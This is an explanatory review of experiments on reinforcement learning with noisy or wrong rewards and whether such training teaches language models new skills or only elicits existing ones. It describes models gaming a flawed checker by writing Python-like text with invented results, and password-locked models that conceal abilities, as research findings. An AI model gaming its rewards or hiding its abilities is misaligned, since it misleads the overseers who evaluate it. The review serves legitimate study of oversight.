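# Experiments to test whether reinforcement learning with noisy rewards works on tasks a language model cannot already do

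## The question: can unreliable rewards teach a model something new?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) further trains a language model after pretraining, its initial training on text. The model samples answers to a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The checker may be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a set of tests for computer code, or a second language model acting as judge. The term comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the DeepSeek-R1 model made the method popular. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker error, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

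The checkers that assign rewards make mistakes, and researchers have deliberately added more to see how much error training can tolerate. In some experiments, it tolerated a surprising amount. In a 2025 experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and their model still finished within four points of one trained without errors. But most of these experiments used models that could already solve some of the tasks. It is much less clear what happens when a model can't do the task at all before training.

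The answer matters most where good checks are scarce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts crisp tasks such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically flawed. The paper's main examples come from AI safety research, such as deciding what a model's behaviour in a test implies about its behaviour in real use. An expert can read only a few such outputs and will misjudge some of them. This is part of a general problem called scalable oversight, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes as getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce, or less capable than the system under supervision. If the findings on noisy rewards held in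 general, a few fallible expert verdicts might be enough to train a model on work it cannot yet do.

### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the DeepSeekMath project. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO scores an answer only against the other answers to the same question. The model samples a group of answers (each one a rollout), and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

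advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are right. With correct rewards, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the checker also rewards one wrong answer by mistake, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48. Both right answers drop to +1.29, the same score the wrongly rewarded answer now gets. This one error changes all eight scores, and training now pushes the model as strongly towards that wrong answer as towards either of the right ones.

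| Rewards in a group of eight | Right answer A | Right answer B | Wrong answer C | Each of the other five wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Checker accepts C | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Checker rejects B | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Checker reverses all eight | −1.73 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the model. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model on mathematics questions, and in about two-thirds of the groups all eight rewards were equal. An accurate checker always gives equal rewards on a question that the model never gets right. If the checker wrongly rewards one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the other seven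 get −0.38, and the model learns from a question that would otherwise have had no effect.

### Error rates, and where the errors fall

A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a missing reward for a right one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts; the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two in Youden's index:

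J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Flipping 40 per cent of all rewards at random gives J = 0.2. For ordinary checkers, Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.9. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.5.

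J affects how fast a model learns, but it doesn't measure how errors are distributed across answers and questions. In the simplest experiments, each answer's reward flips independently with a fixed probability, so errors affect different answers each time and partly cancel over many groups.

Other experimenters flip the rewards for a question's whole group together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that this exactly negates the advantages, as in the last row of the table. If a flip happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign for any p below one half. But when all eight answers are wrong and rewards are all-or-nothing, flipping all eight rewards leaves them identical, and the group still has no effect. Unlike per-answer noise, whole-group noise therefore cannot mislead GRPO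 on a question that the model never solves. An experiment with whole-group flips would understate the danger of noisy rewards on tasks that the model cannot already do.

Real checkers fall somewhere between these two patterns. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within a group, so eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of this correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others.

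Wrong reference answers are a more persistent kind of noise, because the same error recurs each time the question is used. A question yields no rewards if the model never produces its wrong reference answer, but training reinforces the mistake if the model produces it often. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the second, harsher case by replacing correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Data meant to contain only wrong answers can include correct ones by accident. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found correct labels in training data that earlier work had described as entirely wrong, and they reject the claims of robustness based on that data.

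The worst errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a checker's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the question or answer. They trained models on sums with a checker that also accepted any output containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy at arithmetic collapsed. Such a checker can have a very low false-positive rate at the start, when few outputs contain the word, and a very high one later. To detect this failure, an experimenter has to record the true reward, which a perfect checker would give, alongside the reward used in training.

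Expert mistakes probably resemble wrong reference answers and learnable errors more than random errors. A reviewer with a mistaken belief applies it repeatedly. Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to concentrate a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Elicitation and learning

A model's score can rise because training brings out an ability the model already had (elicitation), or because training gives it an ability that no amount of sampling or prompting would have revealed (learning). *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password, and reinforcement learning often worked too, though somewhat less reliably. The models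 improved a lot even though they learned almost nothing new about the task.

Ordinary training can behave in much the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next token, and got right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 sampled attempts. But the paper also finds that much longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

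Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why a big jump in scores is weak evidence that a model has learned something new. Many forms of reinforcement learning include a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. At its optimum, such training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, so right answers that began at one in 10,000 end at roughly 69 per cent. On a short test this would look like a new ability, even though training has only reweighted answers that the model could already give.

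A model's behaviour before training also can't establish whether training taught it something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability may behave identically to one without it. They expect the two cases to differ in how much information training must supply, with little needed to bring out a latent ability and more to teach a missing one.

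### What counts as a task the model cannot do

The usual yardstick is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. The choice of k does a lot of work here. A problem with p = 1 per cent has a pass@1 of 1 per cent, a pass@64 of 47 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) spells out the limit: if every problem has some chance of success, however small, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. "The model cannot do this" therefore means little without a number of attempts attached.

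In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to make the best-known case for elicitation. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that the training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

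At large values of k, a model can also score well by luck. Answers to the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly would score a pass@1024 of about 64 per cent. Models do not guess uniformly, and Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand to see how much luck mattered. Of 25 hard school-level problems that the untrained model solved at least once, 24 had at least one sound solution. For the hardest AIME problems, it was five of six. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found by manual inspection that untrained models frequently reached right answers through flawed reasoning, and it proposes a stricter score that also requires correct reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32.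 Luck is less of a problem in code, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance.

A task can be "beyond the model's competence" in three senses, each stricter than the last. In the mildest sense, the model rarely solves the task. If its starting success rate (the chance of solving the task in one attempt before training) is 1 per cent, about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one right answer, which accurate rewards can reinforce.

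At the next grade, the model never succeeds in a stated number of samples. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a family of programming puzzles in an invented language, on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored zero at pass@128. Plain GRPO with all-or-nothing rewards stalled. When they gave partial credit for each test passed before switching to all-or-nothing rewards, the model learned to solve nearly every puzzle. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods, two of which estimated the value of intermediate steps. None received a single reward, though the methods worked in a setting where the model began with about 20 per cent success. Even zero successes in 128 samples is limited evidence that a model cannot do a task, because training draws far more samples than that. Sun and colleagues generated 768 answers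 per training step, so a success with a one-in-10,000 chance would turn up about every 13 steps.

The strictest grade is a task that needs a component skill the model lacks. A model can fail the whole task without lacking any such skill. If a task has five independent steps and the model gets each right 25 per cent of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds 59 per cent of the time without having learned a new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such composition as a new capability, since the combined reasoning path was absent before. Others would call it elicitation of the parts. Experimenters who test the parts separately can at least report whether the model learned a missing skill or became more reliable at skills it already had.

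### Why the existing results leave the question open

If a checker has false-positive and false-negative rates of 20 per cent each, 80 per cent of its rewards go to right answers on questions that the model solves half the time. On questions that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, only about 4 per cent of the rewards go to right answers, although the checker and J are the same.

A model might still learn in that case, because random false rewards may scatter over many different wrong answers while the true ones accumulate on the right answer. In the idealised analysis by Rad and colleagues, any positive J is eventually enough if right answers turn up at all, but the model stays stuck if they never do. A real language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability, so in practice learning depends on whether right answers appear often enough in a finite training run for their signal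 to stand out from the false rewards. If releasing a latent ability takes as little information as Donoway and colleagues suggest, very noisy rewards could carry enough information to do that but far too little to teach a missing skill.

We should expect a model to improve under heavy noise on tasks within its reach whether or not noisy rewards can teach new skills. Four designs could distinguish these two possibilities: testing combinations of noise levels and starting success rates, training on synthetic tasks absent from the pretraining data, pretraining models under controlled conditions, and training novice-level models with occasional checks by experts.

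## What the published noise experiments tested

Much of the case that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards goes back to one set of experiments from May 2025. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will earn, then scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below that prediction.

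The model wrote four answers to each question. The experimenters reversed all four rewards with probability p, so that right answers received 0 and wrong ones received 1. They tried values of p from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of ten. Without noise, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 75.85 per cent. With rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, it still reached 72.02 per cent. Training collapsed only at 50 per cent, where the rewards carry no information about correctness. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also tolerated 40 per cent reversals, though it learned more slowly.

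Much of the model's rise from 5 to 72 per cent after training on bad feedback probably came from learning to put its answer where the checker looked for it, rather than from learning mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model at 40.8 per cent on the same test before training, and at 71.0 per cent after training with accurate rewards.

Lv and colleagues then stopped rewarding correctness and instead rewarded 40 phrases that often appear in worked reasoning, such as "we know that" and "let me check". Each phrase in an answer added 0.025 to the reward, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 per cent, less than two percentage points below the run with 40 per cent of rewards flipped. It later fell because the model kept reconsidering finished solutions until it reached the length limit.

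The researchers concluded that the model had learned little new knowledge, and that reinforcement learning had made it better at reasoning it could already do after pretraining. If so, the 72 per cent is weak evidence that unreliable feedback can teach a model anything, since feedback that ignored correctness did almost as well.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B trailed the Qwen models even with accurate rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when the rewards were flipped for 30 per cent of questions. At that noise level J is 0.4, so the rewards still favour right answers on average, and Gupta and Joshi note that the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues consider models with such weak reasoning to be of limited interest because few people would use them. But the Llama runs are more relevant than the Qwen runs to tasks a model cannot already do.

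The team also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests for help, using a learned reward model instead of an answer key. In head-to-head comparisons, training with an 85 per cent accurate reward model gave a net advantage of only four points over training with a 75 per cent accurate one, but 25 points over training with a 65 per cent accurate one. The least accurate reward model also gave scores bunched near the midpoint, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap. The researchers acknowledge that training tolerated noise less well here than in mathematics.

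### Flipping rewards together or one at a time

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping them for single answers would add little noise. They expected this to leave some right answers unrewarded, which could at worst slow training. But it also rewards some wrong answers, and nearly all answers are wrong on a question that the model rarely solves. They report no experiment that tests their assumption.

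Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped test results in four patterns at a noise rate of 10 per cent, and recorded each model's best score on 90 held-out problems, scored with the true tests.

| What each flip reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accurate rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
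| All tests for all answers in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all answers in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the reward for each answer separately lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flipping the rewards for the whole group together lowered them by at most 1.4. Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. The size of the gap is uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but separate flips did more harm in both models.

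The choice of algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, so whole-group flips can't mislead the model on a question it never solves. PPO scores each answer against the critic's prediction, so these flips can still affect training. If the flip rate on such a question is 40 per cent, a well-trained critic would come to predict a reward of 0.4. All four wrong answers would then score +0.6 when a flip occurred and −0.4 when it didn't. These scores average out to zero, but they still add noise to the model's updates. Neither team ran both algorithms on the same task.

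Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B. The average loss stayed within one point up to 20 per cent noise and was about two points at 30 per cent. Performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40 per cent and above. The 95 per cent confidence interval at 20 per cent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss larger than one point is quite possible.

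Two features of the set-up make the results look more reassuring than they should. Qwen3 8B already had an average reward of 0.487 before training, so the experiment didn't test an unfamiliar skill. The experimenters also added no noise to the 0.25 penalty for failing to produce a code block. Early answers often ran out of space before they were finished, and the researchers say they can't separate gains in coding from gains in formatting.

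They ran a smaller check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scores were similar at 0, 5 and 30 per cent noise. But training with accurate rewards raised the score only from 0.540 to 0.600, so there was little improvement for noise to reduce.

The team also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the judge's rewards rose. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of right answers, but the answers the smaller one accepted were less often right. Each result comes from one run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates. Still, the weaker judge reduced performance far more than any of the artificial flips at 10 per cent.

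### Labels that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang point out that random flips are a poor model of a faulty answer key, because a key repeats its errors. To test persistent errors, they used a data set that Shao and colleagues had labeled with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's incorrect answers.

Zhu and Kang first checked whether the labels were really wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find labels that matched one, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4 per cent of the data and kept 12,769 problems. A final sample of 100 contained no correct labels, so, with 95 per cent confidence, less than about 3 per cent of the remaining labels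 were correct.

When the correct labels were removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on the AIME contests and 8.5 lower on the easier AMC contests than the same model trained on accurate labels. The average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels to 9.8 points with all labels wrong, and there was no threshold below which the noise was harmless. Five modified training algorithms failed to close the gap at 50 per cent noise, including one that Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rates.

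The model easily learned to match the wrong labels, because they were mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149 per cent higher than with accurate labels. Its choice of words became more predictable, and its answers to AIME problems shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens (word fragments) to 932. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model's habitual errors, so the model explores fewer alternatives.

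The pass@k results are more direct evidence about learning. Training on accurate labels raised the model's score above the untrained model's, even when both models had several attempts. Training on wrong labels helped only with a single attempt. With more attempts, the trained model scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained one. So training on noisy labels can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Training on wrong labels also did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required format.

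Training on random whole numbers as labels was even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Zhu and Kang don't explain the drop. It may have happened because random labels produce rare but strong rewards. The experiments used groups of 16 answers, and if only one answer in a group happens to match the label, its advantage is +3.87. A model attempting tasks beyond its ability could have the same problem, with rare rewards that mostly go to wrong answers.

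Zhu and Kang also tested noise from human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set that pairs questions in English with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. These errors are the closest to an expert's mistakes of all the noise in these experiments. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on corrected ones.

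### Maths, science and graph tasks

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports training Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science and graph puzzles as well as mathematics. The researchers expected mathematics to be common in pretraining data, science less so, and graph puzzles rare. The puzzles came from a program that can generate them at several levels of difficulty.

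For each noise level, the team randomly chose a share of the training problems and replaced each chosen problem's label with the model's most common wrong answer in 96 samples. They then trained the model with GRPO for 496 updates, using groups of eight answers, mostly on sets of 2,048 problems.

With up to 30 per cent of labels corrupted, most combinations of model and subject achieved results close to those with accurate labels. At higher rates, the results varied by model and subject. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70 per cent of labels wrong, but deteriorated from 50 per cent on graph tasks, the subject they had probably seen least. Llama deteriorated from 50 per cent in maths and science.

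The 70 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain because an automatic checker identified the model's incorrect answers, and the paper describes no second check. Some of the labels counted as wrong may have been correct, the same flaw Zhu and Kang found in the earlier data.

The researchers found that quick mastery of the training problems was generally a sign that a model would be less robust to wrong labels on that task. They measured speed by counting the updates needed for the average reward to reach 99 per cent of its maximum. With eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates and Llama-3.2-3B took 55. With eight graph problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 150 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 29. In maths, Llama's training reward rose almost identically at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising labels whether they were right or wrong.

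A second measure was whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answer, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. In maths, Llama often reached right answers with reasoning that didn't support them. In science, all the models did well, and on graph tasks Qwen and Llama scored about the same. The researchers then counted how many different well-supported lines of reasoning each model produced. This combined measure matched the results in all three subjects, but with so few combinations to compare, it is better treated as a hypothesis than an established predictor.

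### The problems that the filter removed

All of these results come from problems that the models could already solve some of the time. Before training, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept only the problems that the model got right between 1 and 15 times. They also dropped the smaller models from the graph tasks because those models solved none of the problems in 16 attempts.

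The filter makes training more efficient, but it removes most of the problems that would show whether noisy rewards can teach a model something new. A problem the model solves in 1 per cent of attempts on average has a 15 per cent chance of passing the filter, and one it solves in 0.1 per cent of attempts has a chance below 2 per cent.

The researchers sorted the remaining problems into 15 groups by number of successes and drew from each group in turn, so the training problems were not concentrated near the lower limit. If every group had enough problems, the average starting success rate would be 50 per cent. Fewer problems were available for graph tasks, where the largest training sets had 882 problems for Qwen and 256 for Llama.

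Removing the filter would also change the effect of label corruption. When a model never solves a problem, it gets no rewards if the label is correct, but many if the label is its own most common mistake. Even if only 10 per cent of such problems had wrong labels, every reward would initially go to a wrong answer. The finding that models tolerate 30 or 70 per cent corruption therefore can't be applied to these problems.

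The filter roughly evened out the starting success rates, so differences in those rates are unlikely to be the whole reason why Qwen was more fragile on graph tasks than in maths. Familiarity with the subject may have an independent effect. However, the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the graph experiments also used larger models and fewer problems.

### More pretraining or examples of reasoning

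Llama-3.2-3B failed most consistently, so the researchers tried to strengthen it before reinforcement learning. They continued pretraining one copy on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then made two fine-tuned versions of each copy using worked answers to the same 43,500 problems, one with long reasoning traces and one with only the final solutions. They trained the resulting four models with reinforcement learning, with 70 per cent of labels corrupted.

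| Model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | Fine-tuned on final solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No meaningful gain | No meaningful gain |
| Llama with continued pretraining | Largest gain | Modest gain |

They repeated the comparison without corrupted labels in two other settings, one with only eight training problems and one with the model's own majority answer as the label. In both, only the models trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. The paper's main conclusion is that such traces are necessary under weak supervision, and that continued pretraining amplifies their effect.

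The results with corrupted labels don't fit that conclusion so well. Under heavy noise, Llama improved only with continued pretraining. Reasoning traces didn't help the original model, but they increased the improvement in the model with continued pretraining, which was modest without them.

This comparison supports the view that tolerance depends on what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins, but it doesn't show why. The extra mathematics may have made right answers more common, so that more of the rewards were correct. Or it may have given the model skills that helped it generalise from the few correct labels. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare models with different pretraining but the same starting success rate. The comparison also covers only one small model, one subject and one noise level.

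### Unfamiliar logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in August 2025 with a different method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles with several kinds of reward. Before training, they measured each model's pass@k on every task to judge how well the model's abilities matched the task, a property they call model–task alignment. Their tests included SynLogic, a collection of 35 kinds of logic puzzle on which both models started near zero, and Operation, a more familiar set of puzzles.

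| Model and test | Before training | Accurate rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.8 |

Incorrect rewards produced large gains for Qwen on MATH-500 and for both models on Operation, but none on SynLogic. Both models could learn the SynLogic puzzles, since accurate rewards raised their scores by 20 points or more. This is the most direct published evidence that incorrect rewards can help on familiar tasks but fail on tasks a model can barely do.

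Memorised test questions don't explain the pattern. When the researchers gave Qwen the first 80 per cent of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 40.2 per cent of cases, a strong sign that it had seen the questions in training. It never did so for Operation, yet incorrect rewards helped there too.

The experiment did not test rewards that were only partly wrong, or models that started with no ability. Wu and colleagues compared accurate rewards with rewards that were random or incorrect throughout. Random rewards took Qwen to 10.2 per cent on SynLogic. A model might still learn these puzzles with 10 or 20 per cent of rewards wrong. The models also had some ability at the puzzles before training. In a follow-up, the researchers trained each model on a single puzzle, and a puzzle that the model had solved once in 16 attempts was enough for rapid progress.

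### Which contradictions disappear

Some of these papers describe models as robust to noise, and others call noise destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that differences in the kind of error explain most of these contradictions. Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues mainly studied random flips, which partly cancel out. Zhu and Kang studied fixed labels that matched the model's own mistakes, and these errors don't cancel out.

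The percentages of flipped rewards and corrupted labels aren't comparable either. Flipping 70 per cent of rewards gives J = −0.4, so training would favour wrong answers. Corrupting 70 per cent of labels is much milder, because each corrupted label rewards only one particular wrong answer. If that answer accounts for 30 per cent of the model's mistakes on a typical problem, the false-negative rate is 70 per cent but the false-positive rate is only 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent, so J is still slightly positive, at 0.09.

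Training settings account for other differences. Gupta and Joshi cite work by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. El Mansouri's team trained for a fixed number of passes, penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and left out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring the clipping recovered about six points in a short test. Methods that correct for known error rates give mixed results because they work on random errors but fail on labels that are wrong for particular questions.

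The kind of noise can't explain every disagreement, however. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and Zhu and Kang both used the model's own mistakes as labels. The first describes Qwen as robust in mathematics with 70 per cent of labels wrong, while Zhu and Kang find no safe level of noise. They differ mostly because they use different baselines. The first checks whether the model still improves on its starting score, and Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of a model trained on accurate labels, so both descriptions can be true of the same model.

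Zhu and Kang trained a model with every label wrong, and it still did better on a single attempt than it had before training. Rewards for right answers can't have caused that gain, because there were almost none. Some of the gains attributed to robustness to noise therefore probably come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

The theory that explains why Qwen tolerates random flips doesn't predict Llama's collapse at a 30 per cent flip rate. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards sometimes improve Qwen models.

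### What a better experiment must repair

The most serious defect of the published experiments is their narrow range of starting ability. A better experiment would measure starting success with hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, because 16 attempts are too few to tell problems the model rarely solves from problems it can't solve. It would also keep the problems the model never solved, and apply the same noise to easy, hard and unsolved problems. Wu and colleagues came closest with SynLogic, but they didn't test the intermediate noise levels that an actual checker or expert would produce.

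False positives and false negatives also need separate tests, since false positives should matter far more on tasks that a model almost never solves. Plesner and colleagues varied the two rates separately, but they couldn't tell which type of error was worse because they flipped whole groups. With this method, swapping the two rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the formatting penalty. An experimenter would need to introduce errors answer by answer and compare the results with those from labels that are consistently wrong. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a checker's accuracy can change as the model's answers change.

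The labels need an independent check. Zhu and Kang needed GPT-5 Pro, a second automatic judge and manual inspection to be reasonably sure that their wrong labels were wrong. Using tasks whose answers a program can compute exactly would avoid much of this work.

Several papers also report the best score reached during training, which hides any later decline. Results would be fairer to compare if experimenters stopped training at a fixed point, ran each setting several times and recorded the true reward throughout. They should report pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy, because the two moved in opposite directions in Zhu and Kang's experiment. They should also teach the answer format before the noisy training starts. Otherwise, a model that only learns where to write its answer can appear to have learned mathematics.

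The experiments also covered a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Mathematics is Qwen's strongest subject, and Qwen models may have memorised the tests, so the results are a poor guide to how other models would do on unfamiliar work.

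A comparison with accurate rewards shows how much the noise reduces performance, but not whether the model learned anything from the noisy rewards. To test that, each noisy run needs a control that starts from the same model and receives rewards with no information about correctness. Lv and colleagues had such a control, which rewarded reasoning phrases, and it scored within two points of the run with 40 per cent of rewards flipped. Only an improvement over this kind of control could be evidence that the model learned from the correct part of a noisy signal.

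## Control runs that measure elicitation alone

Four controls can show how much of a gain in a noise experiment comes from something other than learning.

| Control | How to run it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Train as usual, but let chance decide each reward | Gains from the training procedure itself |
| Format-only rewards | Reward any answer in the required format | Gains from presenting answers the way the checker expects |
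| More samples from the untrained model | Allow as many attempts as training used, with a good prompt | Abilities that sampling or prompting already reveals |
| A model with a hidden ability | Give the noisy rewards to a model trained to conceal a skill | How much elicitation the noisy rewards can produce |

An experimenter can take the gain from noisy rewards and subtract the gains from random and format-only rewards. The model with a hidden ability is a positive control. If it improves, the cause is elicitation, because the model already had the ability.

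### What random rewards can do

The best-known random-reward result is in *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps of GRPO with several different sources of reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4 per cent before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
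| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common answer labelled as incorrect | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss ignored the answer's content, yet the model improved nearly three-quarters as much as it did with an accurate answer key. If a noisy checker had produced the same 21.4-point gain, the result would have looked like strong evidence that a model can learn from noisy rewards. The run with incorrect answers is less informative because Zhu and Kang later found correct labels in its data.

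Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it already wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. When the researchers made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

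Subtracting the random-reward gain from the accurate-reward gain leaves 7.7 points that seem to depend on correct feedback. This estimate is rough because the model improved in different ways in the two runs. With accurate rewards, it used more code at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was really learning.

Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with accurate rewards, and Llama models often got worse when rewards were uninformative. A random-reward control therefore has to use the same model as the noisy run. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward controls as a routine check, along with tests on several model families.

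### Formatting and prompts

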